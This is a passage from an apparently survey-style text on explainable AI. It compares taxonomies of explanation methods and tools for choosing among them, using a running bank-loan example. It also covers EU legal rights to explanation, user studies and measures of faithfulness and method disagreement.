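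The other four papers, including those by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Angelov and colleagues (2021), and Belle and Papantonis (2021), take a **mixed** approach. They first divide methods into ante-hoc and post-hoc, then divide the post-hoc ones by whether they are model-agnostic. The lowest level has roughly four categories: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

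The mixed approach causes the most trouble because its four lowest categories are based on four different criteria. Suppose an analyst runs LIME on our applicant's refusal and draws the weights as a bar chart. The weighted sum simplifies the bank's network. Its weights show the relevance of each feature, the chart is visual, and the explanation is local because it covers only one applicant. LIME fits all four categories, but a diagram with four separate boxes suggests it belongs in only one.

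### One method, several labels

The next table shows some of the labels that Speith collected. A dash means that the paper did not classify the method.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model | explanation by simplification | feature importance (perturbation-based) | explaining with surrogates |
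| TCAV | concept model | – | – | meta-explanation |
| DeepLIFT | – | feature relevance | feature importance (perturbation-based) | leveraging structure |
| Integrated gradients | – | feature relevance | feature importance (gradient-based) | local perturbations |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | local explanation | example-based explanation | – |

**LIME** is classified both as a surrogate method, also called "explanation by simplification", and as a feature importance method. It belongs in both categories because it fits a surrogate and reports the surrogate's weights as importance scores. Schwalbe and Finzel call LIME a corner case for this reason. Søgaard points out the same overlap in a textbook by Molnar, which has separate categories for interpretable models and summaries of features.

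The two labels for **TCAV** describe different steps of one procedure. In the earlier example of seasonal work, the analyst first measured the concept's effect on one applicant's score, and "concept model" fits this step. The analyst then combined the results for many applicants into one frequency, which is roughly what Samek and Müller mean by "meta-explanation". An analyst who stopped after one applicant would have a concept-based explanation but no meta-explanation.

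Zhang and colleagues classify TCAV as a global attribution, the same kind of explanation as a heatmap but with wider coverage, while Vilone and Longo classify it as a numerical explanation.

McDermid and colleagues say that **DeepLIFT** works by perturbation and **integrated gradients** does not, while Samek and Müller say the reverse. A network with a single unit shows how this can happen. Let the output be f(x) = max(0, x − 1), with an input of 3 and a reference input of 0. The output is 2 at the input and 0 at the reference.

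DeepLIFT compares these two runs. The output rose by 2 while the input rose by 3, so the ratio is 2/3, and x gets a score of 2/3 × 3 = 2. This calculation compares the real input with a changed one and uses no derivatives, which explains the label "perturbation-based". In a larger network, however, DeepLIFT must compute such a ratio for every unit and pass the results back layer by layer. This requires access to the network's structure, which Samek and Müller's label reflects.

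Integrated gradients increases x from 0 to 3 in small steps and takes the derivative at each step. The derivative is 0 when x is below 1 and 1 when x is above 1, so its average is 2/3 and the score is again 2/3 × 3 = 2. "Gradient-based" is right because the method uses derivatives, but "perturbations" is also defensible because it evaluates them at many altered inputs.

Both labels therefore partly fit each method, and the authors had to choose which part of the procedure to emphasise. The conflict disappears if we classify the methods by the direction of the computation or the access it normally needs. Søgaard classes both methods as backward, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* puts both under backpropagation. Classifying them by scope, however, creates a new conflict. Zhang and colleagues call the two methods semi-local, presumably because each compares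 the input with a reference, while most other authors call them local.

**Counterfactual explanations** are local because they concern one output, and example-based because the changed input they present is a kind of example. Speith also proposes grouping them with TCAV under feature relevance, since both show which features matter. This is less convincing, because "You would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 35%" identifies one feature that could change the decision but doesn't score any features, and it leaves out the late payments. Speith partly concedes the difference by suggesting that feature relevance may need subcategories.

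### Four causes

Taxonomies sometimes use different terms for the same category. For example, "simplification" and "surrogate" name one category, and "feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance" name another. These synonyms confuse newcomers, but anyone with a list of them can translate between taxonomies.

It is worse when one word names two categories, because a reader may not notice. "Simplification" could also mean making the original model simpler, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call architecture modification. Schwalbe and Finzel use "hybrid" for a method that needs some access to a model's internals, while Zhong uses it for a procedure that combines several methods, such as a counterfactual search guided by SHAP scores. A list of synonyms doesn't help here, so the reader has to look up each author's definition.

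The labels in the table conflict mainly because the categories overlap. In all five rows, more than one label is true, so authors could agree completely about what the method does and still choose different labels. Authors can prevent this by allowing several labels per method or by splitting the categories into separate dimensions.

Real disagreements about methods are much rarer. Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, do not include visual or local explanations among model-specific methods. Speith considers this unfounded, and Grad-CAM is a counterexample because it works only on convolutional networks and draws a heatmap for one image. Bodria and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe layer-wise relevance propagation as model-agnostic. These claims are false under any definition of the categories, so they need to be corrected rather than translated into another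 taxonomy's terms.

### More dimensions or fewer

Speith proposes combining the approaches. The combined taxonomy keeps the conceptual approach's separate dimensions, adds one for functioning and one for results, and lets a method have several categories on the same dimension. All the labels for LIME in the table are then compatible, because LIME can be classified as post-hoc, model-agnostic and local, with perturbation as its functioning and both surrogate and feature relevance as its result.

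Allowing multiple labels per dimension increases the number of possible classifications. Even with only one category per dimension, a post-hoc method could have any of 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 336 combinations of applicability, scope, functioning, result and output format, although many of them make no sense. Multiple labels also make mistakes harder to spot. If a method may be both gradient-based and perturbation-based, a reader can't tell whether an author who gives it both labels analysed it carefully or was unsure.

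Speith therefore also proposes a searchable database in which experts would classify as many methods as possible. This would be more useful than another diagram, since most readers want to look up a particular method. But somebody would have to maintain it and decide between conflicting entries, and using more dimensions doesn't resolve those conflicts.

Søgaard uses only two dimensions, local or global and forward or backward, which give four classes. Søgaard hopes to prove results that hold for whole classes, and argues, for example, that no two methods from different classes can be equivalent. Researchers looking for equivalent methods could then compare only methods within the same class.

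Different procedures can compute the same numbers, which weakens that argument. Exact baseline Shapley values need only forward runs of the model, while integrated gradients uses a backward pass. But the two methods give the same values for every linear model, including the bank's weighted sum s, because both multiply a feature's weight by its difference from the baseline.

Søgaard's scheme also omits much of what a user wants to know. It classes attention weights, LIME and influence functions as local and forward, although attention weights describe a step inside a network, LIME scores input features and influence functions score training examples. Our applicant couldn't tell from the class what kind of answer to expect. The scheme also defines "global" in a way few other authors do, which adds another meaning to a word that already had several.

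### A shared vocabulary

Other researchers have tried to agree on terms before defining categories. In *A Global Taxonomy of Interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues report on an online round table in April 2021 with 18 invited experts from law, ethics, cognitive psychology, machine learning, symbolic AI, sociology, labour rights and healthcare research.

Graziani and colleagues give "transparent" as an example of a word that these fields use differently. In EU legislation it means disclosure, while among engineers it means understanding. Graziani and colleagues compare this to a car. An engineer who wants a transparent car thinks of pistons and how they drive the engine, while a legislator thinks of what the driver needs to know to start, steer and stop it.

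The group based its shared definition on mathematical logic, where one theory interprets another if a translation between them preserves every theorem. It proposes that an AI system is interpretable if someone can translate its working principles and outcomes into language humans understand without affecting the system's validity. The group's vocabulary gives each term a global definition where possible, followed by the exceptions. In EU law, for instance, interpretability means supplying meaningful information about a system's logic, significance and likely consequences, while in sociology it must include a relationship of trust between human and machine.

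This format shows disagreement openly, and Graziani and colleagues say they don't want to impose one taxonomy over another. It helps a lawyer and an engineer who are writing a document together see where they will misunderstand each other. But the different meanings remain, and the shared definition is too strict for many methods. An imperfect surrogate doesn't preserve every "theorem", so Graziani and colleagues relax the definition to allow approximations.

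People who agree on a definition can still disagree about what falls under it. Even with definitions to work from, one paper applies its terms inconsistently. Its text recommends local methods for achieving interpretability, but its classification marks none of the four local families, which include local surrogates and counterfactuals, as providing it.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from two international standards organisations, covers the objectives of explainability and the approaches that can achieve them for different stakeholders. A standards body has more authority than a round table, and contracts and procurement rules can refer to its specifications, which gives companies a reason to adopt the terms that no survey can offer. However, ISO issues technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, or where agreement on a full international standard is not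 yet possible. Researchers do not have to follow them, and the old terms will remain in older papers.

### Describing the steps instead of the method

Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations, or GFGE, published in October 2026, avoids the question of which category a method belongs to. It assigns roles to the steps of a procedure, and a method can have several steps with the same role:

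- **Data interpretation** establishes what the input features mean and which of them can change.
- **Model interpretation** reads something that the model itself uses, such as a rule or a prototype.
- **Output interpretation** records what the model outputs.
- **Post-hoc analysis** covers any additional work, such as altering inputs, fitting a surrogate or searching for a counterfactual.
- **Aggregation** selects the findings and presents them to a particular audience.

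Suppose the bank uses SHAP to guide a search for a counterfactual. Data interpretation shows that the applicant can't undo past late payments. Post-hoc analysis shows that the debt ratio lowered the score most, so the bank tries lower ratios in another post-hoc step. Output interpretation confirms that a ratio of 35% yields a score of 0.80, and aggregation turns this into a sentence for the applicant. A conventional taxonomy would have to classify the whole procedure as an attribution method, a counterfactual method or both. GFGE also requires a record of where each claim came from and what it assumes, so an auditor could see that nobody had checked whether the applicant can realistically reduce their debts.

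The framework also works well for explanations that look identical but have different sources. A bank might show an applicant the rule "if the debt ratio is above 40%, refuse". If the bank's model consists of such rules, reading the rule is model interpretation. If an analyst extracted the rule from a neural network, it comes from post-hoc analysis. The rule is certain to match the model only in the first case.

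GFGE is less useful for the older disputes. Its post-hoc role covers LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which avoids the dispute over whether DeepLIFT is perturbation-based but doesn't distinguish the four methods. Users also need a question, an audience and a context before they can fill in the framework, so it is better suited to documenting an explanation than to choosing a method based on its design.

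It is also unclear whether two people would assign the same roles. Zhong compared GFGE with two other frameworks, including Schwalbe and Finzel's, by classifying three methods chosen to test the framework's boundaries, with no second coder or user study. Zhong proposes a test in which at least two people would independently apply fixed rules to unfamiliar methods and report how often they agreed. This test would be just as valuable for every other taxonomy in this section, since authors have mostly shown that their categories can hold a set of methods, but not that other people would classify those methods the same way.

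### Do readers need a single taxonomy?

Speith doubts that one taxonomy could serve everyone, and compares this to explanatory pluralism in the philosophy of science, the view that different kinds of explanation can be legitimate for the same thing. A functioning-based taxonomy suits people inventing a new method, because they want to know how existing ones work. People adding explanations to a product usually know what its users need to see, so they can use a result-based taxonomy. Researchers who want an overview of the field are better off with a taxonomy that classifies methods along separate dimensions.

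Psychologists might instead want a taxonomy based on kinds of explanation. It could help them test which kind works best in which situation, even if it ignored gradients. Speith points to Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things to one another. Miller concluded that good explanations are contrastive, selective, free of probabilities and adapted to what the recipient already knows.

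Specialised fields also need categories that others, such as banking, would not use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* adds a level for regions and whole slides between local and global, because tissue images are so large that software usually processes each one in many patches. A pathologist uses an explanation of one patch differently from an explanation of the whole slide, even though both are about the same patient.

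This is a good defence of having many taxonomies, but it doesn't apply to every disagreement. Speith recommends the mixed approach for newcomers because papers that use it cover so many methods, but also warns that its layout is highly misleading. Newcomers are the least able to notice that its categories overlap.

Conflicting labels also cause errors when people combine studies. Suppose 30 medical papers use integrated gradients and 10 use DeepLIFT. A reviewer who followed McDermid and colleagues would report 10 papers with perturbation-based methods, and one who followed Samek and Müller would report 30. Someone who read both reviews might conclude that perturbation had become three times as popular, although both covered the same papers.

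Several taxonomies can coexist usefully only if authors make it possible to translate between them. The pathology review gives a simple example. It discusses attention weights together with backpropagation-based methods, but explains that it does so for convenience and that attention needs no backward pass. A reader who prefers another taxonomy can then reclassify attention weights without having to work out again how they are computed.

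## Choosing a method for a purpose

The properties in a taxonomy can help a bank choose the one or two methods it needs to explain its refusals. Some properties rule a method out. Grad-CAM can't explain a model without convolutional layers, and an auditor who doesn't have the training data can't run influence functions. Other properties only make a method more or less suitable. A chart of 20 SHAP scores is a poor explanation to send a customer, but the bank could describe the three largest in a sentence.

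A method that fails any requirement is unsuitable, however good it is otherwise, but a clumsy format can be worth tolerating. It therefore makes sense to exclude unsuitable methods first and then compare the rest. Researchers have built several tools for this, which differ mainly in which of the two steps they cover.

### Ruling methods out

*PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automatically rules out incompatible methods. It identifies the kinds of layer in a model, then checks a table of the architectures and data types each method supports. For one model that answers questions about pictures, this leaves nine methods. The program then tries different settings for each method and keeps the settings that score best on a test of faithfulness.

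For the bank's neural network, the lookup table leaves only LIME and KernelSHAP. It lists integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation for images, text and time series, but not for structured data such as loan applications. There is no mathematical reason for this, and Kim and colleagues themselves apply both methods to a network that predicts kidney injury from 79 features in hospital records. Users who rely on the program can easily miss such an omission because they never see the methods it has removed. The table also contains only feature attribution methods, so someone who needs a counterfactual would get a list of methods that run but don't produce one.

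The fact sheets that Sokol and Flach propose cover far more properties. Nine are functional, and an engineer can use them as a checklist. They include the type of prediction, the kinds of feature a method accepts, how much computation it needs and any assumptions it makes, such as that features are independent. Another eleven concern usability, meaning what the recipient would want. For example, a customer can act on an explanation that mentions the number of their active loans, but not on one that mentions their age. If a customer with three loans is refused a fourth, and repaying any of the three would get it approved, the most recent loan will seem the most natural reason for the refusal.

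Functional properties are mostly used to exclude methods and usability properties to rank them, but whether a property excludes a method depends on the situation. For an auditor who can only query the model, integrated gradients is impractical on a large image but still possible on a small table. An explanation that takes three minutes to compute is fast enough for a letter but too slow for a customer at the counter. Brevity is usually a preference, but it becomes a requirement if the bank sends its decisions by text message. The need to keep a model secret can also exclude a method. Sokol and Flach point out that counterfactuals for a rule-based model are likely to reveal its exact thresholds, and suggest vaguer advice, such as "slightly more", as one remedy. Vaguer advice protects the bank but is less useful to the applicant.

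In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) object that such fact sheets mix the properties of a method with the needs of the people who use it. Privacy, for instance, might mean hiding the model, other customers' records or certain features, so a general entry about privacy is of little use to a particular bank. They therefore use two separate cards. An "ID card" describes what the method is compatible with, what its explanations contain, how to run it and how it produces its results. A second card describes the person's needs and limits. A data scientist fills it in by asking, for example, whether the person wants to know how to change the decision, how much time they have to read the explanation, and whether they may see other people's data.

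An expert then has to match the cards by hand. One property can serve several needs and one need can depend on several properties, so Vermeire and colleagues conclude that no general mapping exists, and ask the expert to write down the reasons for each choice. The cards were a prototype that the researchers still planned to test on real cases. A weakness also remains despite the separation, because the ID card includes measured properties, such as fidelity and stability, that a method's inventor can report only for the models they tried, not for the bank's.

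### Starting from a question

Another approach is to begin with what the person wants to know. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat every explanation as the answer to a question and sort the questions people ask about AI into nine categories. Three of these concern the training data, the output and the model's performance, which ordinary documentation can largely cover. The other six call for an explanation method:

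| Question | In the loan example | Methods that can answer it include |
|---|---|---|
| How? | How does the model assess applicants in general? | global feature importance; a tree or rules that imitate the whole model |
| Why? | Why did this application score 0.71? | feature attribution; local rules; similar cases |
| Why not? | Why didn't the bank approve it? | counterfactual explanations |
| What if? | What would the score be with a debt ratio of 40%? | plots of how the output changes with a feature |
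| How to be that? | What would get this applicant approved? | counterfactual explanations |
| How to still be this? | How far could an approved applicant's debts rise before the bank refused? | local rules; plots of how the output changes with a feature |

The content of a method's explanations can therefore rule it out, just as the type of data can. SHAP scores can be used to answer "why?", but not "how to be that?" (how the input would have to change to get a different prediction), however they are presented.

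Liao and colleagues tested the questions in interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM. The interviews yielded 170 questions from users, of which 124 fitted the nine categories and 22 were too specific to one product to generalise. The remaining 24 led to additions to the list. The researchers had started from questions that existing methods could answer, and the additions show that this approach can miss questions that users have.

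The interviews also showed that the question alone may not be enough. Users of a supply-chain tool wanted to know why it predicted a late delivery because the reason determined what they did next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, therefore argue that guidelines based on people's roles are too coarse. In their process, designers first collect questions from the users of a particular product, then use those questions to agree on a method with the engineers. This seems right for our applicant, who might ask "why?" on the day of the refusal and "how to be that?" a month later.

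Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, offer something quicker, a decision tree for choosing among the methods in IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit. It asks whether the person wants a fixed explanation or an interactive one, whether the explanation is about the data or the model, and whether it should cover one output or all of them. It then asks whether the model can explain itself or needs a post-hoc method, and finally what form the explanation should take. They follow three people from a bank through it:

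- A **loan officer** wants to check the approval of a customer called Alice. The path is fixed, model, local, post-hoc and then "samples". It leads to ProtoDash, which finds similar applicants in the data.
- A **refused applicant**, Bob, takes the same path but chooses "features" at the end. This leads to the Contrastive Explanations Method, which looks for the smallest set of facts that is enough for the refusal and for facts that have to be absent.
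- A **bank executive** wants to know whether the model is reasonable overall. The path turns to global, post-hoc and "surrogate", and ends at ProfWeight, which uses a complex network to improve the training of a simple model.

The tree is easy to use, but Bob's path shows two gaps. The "features" branch groups counterfactuals with SHAP and LIME, so it doesn't separate the methods that would show Bob what to change from those that wouldn't. The tree also has no question about access to the model. The toolkit's code classifies the Contrastive Explanations Method as white-box, meaning it generally needs the model's internals, so someone advising Bob from outside the bank could answer every question correctly and arrive at a method they can't run.

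*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) criticises the tree for considering the implementation and the data but not the needs of end users. Arya and colleagues did consider what Bob and Alice's loan officer needed, but they did so before using the tree. The Explanation Ontology is an attempt to record that reasoning in a vocabulary that software can read. It defines nine types of explanation and the conditions for producing each. For example, a case-based explanation requires a similar earlier case, and a contrastive one requires a second possible recommendation and the facts that would have led to it. A designer can also query the ontology. A search for models that can produce a trace of their own steps returns knowledge-based systems and decision trees.

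These conditions exclude explanations for which the bank lacks the information, a check that the other tools hardly include. The conditions matter in practice. When Chari and colleagues studied how clinicians would use a system for treating diabetes, more than half of the explanations needed drew on general experience ("everyday" explanations) or on the patient's wider situation ("contextual" ones), and SHAP and LIME supply neither kind. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) extends the ontology to fifteen types and applies it to credit approval, among other cases. But a type such as "contrastive" is still broad, and the user has to choose a particular algorithm within it.

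*VirtualXAI* (Makridis, Koukos and colleagues, 2025) largely bypasses a priori properties. It matches a new dataset to similar ones and recommends the method that scored best on those. The candidates are SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which don't all explain the same thing. The system could recommend a partial dependence plot, which shows an average over applicants, to a bank that wanted to explain one refusal. A language model simulating 100 personas rated how understandable the methods are, and no real users took part.

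### Four people and one refusal

The loan example shows how much the properties can help in choosing a method. Suppose the bank uses a neural network that scored our applicant at 0.71, below the threshold of 0.80. Two more methods are relevant. DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations) searches for several different changes that would reverse a decision. LORE (local rule-based explanations) produces a rule that describes the decision and a similar rule that leads to a different decision.

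| Person | Question | Properties required | Methods left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What would have got me the loan? | explains one decision, including the threshold; proposes a change; reveals nobody else's data | DiCE and other counterfactual searches; LORE |
| Loan officer | Is this recommendation sound? | explains one output; mentions facts the officer can check; ready within seconds | similar past loans; SHAP; LIME; integrated gradients |
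| Developer | Why does the model misjudge some applicants? | explains errors; covers many cases | SHAP scores for the error; clusters of explanations; influence functions |
| Regulator | Does the model disadvantage a group without good reason? | covers groups; needs only queries; another examiner can repeat it | individual curves split into groups by GADGET; SHAP scores for a sample; pairs of applications that differ in one feature |

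For the **applicant**, the properties almost determine which method to use. The bank still has to choose which of the possible changes to mention and work out whether the applicant can make any of them. It must also decide whether to honor its explanation after retraining the model, because an applicant who has reduced their debt ratio to 35% could otherwise be refused again.

If the applicant suspects a mistake in the file, they need to know which facts counted against them, so an attribution becomes useful. Suppose only one of the two late payments was real. Under the logistic formula used earlier, correcting the record would raise the score from 0.71 to 0.79, but the bank would still refuse. An applicant who saw only the counterfactual about debts might not think to check the late payments.

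More methods are suitable for the **loan officer**, and they support different kinds of check. SHAP scores show whether the model relied on something odd. Similar past loans let the officer compare the applicant with people whose repayment the bank knows about. Liao and colleagues' interviews support using similar loans. A designer of a clinical tool said that doctors already know how to choose treatments and want help with everything around the decision, not an account of how the system reached its answer. However, similar loans are evidence about lending and may reveal little about the network. ProtoDash is listed in IBM's toolkit as a method for explaining data, even though it is under the branch for explaining a model in the decision tree. The officer also has to decide what "similar" means, including whether two customers with the same debts but different jobs count.

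Another option for officers in the toolkit is TED, which learns from past decisions and the reasons officers wrote for them. It returns a recommendation and a reason in the officers' own language. But TED requires training a new model, so the bank can't use it to explain the network it already has.

The **developer** has full access, so the properties rule out few methods. TreeSHAP won't work because the model isn't a tree, and TracIn won't work if nobody saved checkpoints. The developer can use any of the others and has to choose which to try first. A sensible start would be a method that takes little compute and covers many cases, such as clustering the SHAP scores of applicants whom the model misjudged. If one cluster came mostly from a single branch, influence functions could then identify past loans that may have caused the errors. The methods' properties don't show whether those loans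 are the cause, so the developer would have to remove or correct them, retrain the model and see whether the errors disappeared.

The **regulator** resembles Arya and colleagues' bank executive, for whom the tree leads to a surrogate. A surrogate would be risky here because it can depend on race even if the model doesn't, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. The methods in the table query the real model instead. To make the result repeatable, the regulator has to fix the random choices and publish the sample of applicants.

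The regulator still has to decide which groups to examine, which applicants to include in the sample, and how large a difference needs justifying. The last is a legal judgement that no explanation method can make. Whether the regulator must work with queries alone is also a legal matter, since some regulators may have the power to demand a copy of the network.

### What the law asks for

European law gives refused applicants some rights to an explanation, but it doesn't specify a method. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the customer has consented or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the bank must let the customer express a view, contest the decision and ask for a human to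 step in. Recital 71 adds a right to an explanation of the decision. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but aren't binding, so lawyers have argued for years about whether this right exists.

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) follows those who derive a right to explanation from the right to contest, because people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. It also notes that neither the GDPR nor the official guidelines on it specify what the explanation must contain. Article 12 does require information to be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Trade secrets can limit what a bank must disclose, but they don't entitle it to refuse all information. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that the right of access in Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure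 and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula is not enough, but it might be enough to describe how different data would have changed the result, which is close to giving a counterfactual.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates an explicit right to an explanation. It covers people who are significantly affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system and who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list of high-risk systems includes those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The person can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could apply where a loan officer made the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

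Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, so anyone relying on either article should check the version in force.

Article 86 requires more than a local explanation of a model. SHAP scores for the model's output of 0.71 could help explain the "main elements" of the decision, but they leave out the threshold and any part a loan officer played, so the bank has to add these itself.

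### What legal experts made of the explanations

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge explanations of a refused loan. They trained a random forest on German credit data and showed the experts SHAP scores for the whole model and for the one decision, counterfactuals from DiCE, and rules from LORE. They chose these methods partly by using a later version of Liao and colleagues' table, to answer as many kinds of question as possible. Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of legal adviser to the bank, and the researchers held six interviews.

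None of the methods clearly satisfied them. The SHAP scores for the whole model did worst, because they contained nothing about the customer's own case. The experts were divided on the SHAP scores for the individual decision, and several found the charts confusing. A small majority thought that DiCE's counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, but most doubted that an average customer would understand them. Views on LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the rest. Most experts wanted plain text with the charts. State and colleagues conclude that combining local and global explanations was better than using either alone.

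The experts complained mainly about the content of the explanations. They mostly found the SHAP scores and counterfactuals inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One said that the counterfactuals seemed a great way to make a customer happy but didn't help with assessing the risk of discrimination. "Was this lawful?" is not among Liao and colleagues' nine categories of question, so a bank could answer every question in the table and still not give a lawyer the justification they were looking for.

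The study is too small to rank the methods. Only six experts saw DiCE and four saw LORE, and they were guessing what an average customer would understand. It is better evidence of what lawyers look for, since both the questionnaires and the interviews showed a wish for reasons that justify a decision. The experts also judged the explanations similarly whether or not the refused customer was really a bad risk.

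### How people choose in practice

Few people seem to choose a method as carefully as these tools suggest. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about why they had chosen the explanation method they used in a recent project. Ease of implementation or good documentation was cited by 18 of them (52.9%), popularity by 16 (47.1%) and rigorous research backing by only 10 (29.4%). The sample was small, and some people gave more than one reason.

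Ease of use is a reasonable criterion once unsuitable methods have been ruled out. Good software makes mistakes less likely, and the ID cards have a section for it. Popularity is harder to defend as a criterion, because it depends on what other people wanted to know. The survey doesn't show whether respondents had first ruled out methods that couldn't answer their question, but many seem to have lacked the means to do so. Eight of the 34 said they hadn't known which method to choose, nine were unsure how to set its parameters, and 15 didn't know how to check the quality of the result.

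Feature attribution was by far the most common class among respondents, at 70.6%, but the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques. A taxonomy could have led them to the class but not to one technique within it, as the loan officer's case shows. Only three people gave regulatory compliance as a goal, compared with 20 who wanted to understand patterns in data and 18 who wanted to debug a model. Three quarters of the respondents said that explanations had helped them at least moderately, although people who had found them useless may have been less likely to answer.

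Research papers offer these people limited help. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, and 11% included a user study. Someone using such papers to fill in an ID card or a fact sheet would learn how a method works but little about whom it suits. The papers also focused on different methods than the practitioners did, with 31% covering concept-based explanations and 18% covering feature attribution.

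These percentages are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so its error rate may be about as large as the 11% figures. The 77% figure is more reliable, because errors of that size would still leave new methods in a clear majority of the papers.

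## Whether a method's category predicts its usefulness

Guides to choosing an explanation method mostly recommend a category rather than a specific method. If someone asks why an application scored 0.71, Liao and colleagues suggest feature attribution, but not whether to use SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients. This is good advice only if methods in the same category are interchangeable. If they are, a bank can safely pick the one with the best software, as many practitioners do.

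A method's category predicts its usefulness only if methods in the same category have similar measured properties, such as faithfulness, and those properties make explanations useful. Researchers have often tested whether similar methods behave alike, but much less often whether explanations that score well on these properties help people.

### Four measured properties and many formulas

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected the formulas that researchers use to score explanations, and found that nearly all of them measure one of four properties:

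- **Robustness**, or stability, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Faithfulness** has the meaning given earlier, accuracy about what the model does.
- **Complexity** is how much effort a person needs to understand it.
- **Homogeneity** is whether another property, usually faithfulness, is equally good for different groups. A bank whose explanations were accurate for older customers but not for younger ones would lack it.

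The names vary, and what one paper calls robustness another may call stability or even fidelity. A worse problem is that two formulas for the same property can rank methods in opposite orders. One formula for robustness, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation E among all inputs x′ within a distance r of the original input x:

max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Average-sensitivity takes the mean change instead. Suppose 100 applicants are almost identical to ours. Method A's score for the debt ratio changes by 0.01 for 99 of them and by 0.20 for the other, while method B's score changes by 0.05 for all of them. B is more robust by the maximum change (0.05 versus 0.20), but A is more robust by the average (0.012 versus 0.05). A method that gave every applicant the same explanation would be perfectly robust by both formulas, so robustness is of little use without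 faithfulness.

Faithfulness has even more formulas. Two of them test the features that an explanation names as most important:

comprehensiveness = |f(x) − f(x without those features)|

insufficiency = |f(x) − f(x with only those features)|

High comprehensiveness means that removing the features an explanation names changes the output, and low insufficiency means that those features are enough to reproduce it. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 (refuse) if an applicant has a high debt ratio or any late payments, and 0 otherwise. An applicant has both, but the explanation names only the debt ratio. Comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible value, because the late payments keep the output at 1 when the debt ratio is removed. The debt ratio alone also gives an output of 1, so insufficiency is 0, the best possible value.

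An analyst could measure an explanation's complexity by counting its features. Our applicant's four SHAP scores would then have a complexity of 4, however unequal they are. Another formula uses the entropy of the features' shares of the total, which is 1.21 for these scores and would be 1.39 if all four were the same size. Subhash and colleagues doubt that entropy always matches what people find complex.

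Which kind of error matters more depends on the explanation's purpose. Subhash and colleagues point out that a loan applicant needs a short list of features with no false positives, because acting on any feature in the list should change the decision. A scientist studying proteins might tolerate false positives, which expert knowledge can weed out, but not a list that omits an important feature. The label "feature attribution" doesn't indicate which kind of error a method tends to make.

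### Attribution methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Different scores didn't bother them, since 24 thought that scores from different methods weren't comparable.

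Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both. If one method ranks debts first and late payments second, and another reverses them, feature agreement for the top two is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

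They then compared six attribution methods on two tables (the COMPAS data and German credit records), news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it couldn't fall below 0.6 because the data have only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. On news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly under 0.1.

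The category "gradient-based" was a poor guide to which methods agreed. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. Integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value. But neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. This is probably because plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how fast the output would change, while the other two multiply a rate of change by the size of a feature, which gives something closer to the feature's contribution. As with the function x₁ · x₂ earlier, methods can disagree because they measure different quantities.

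Gradients, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients all pass information backwards through a network. Mattioli and colleagues still assign them to four different philosophical paradigms, because the methods' inventors assumed different things about what an explanation is and how anyone could know it.

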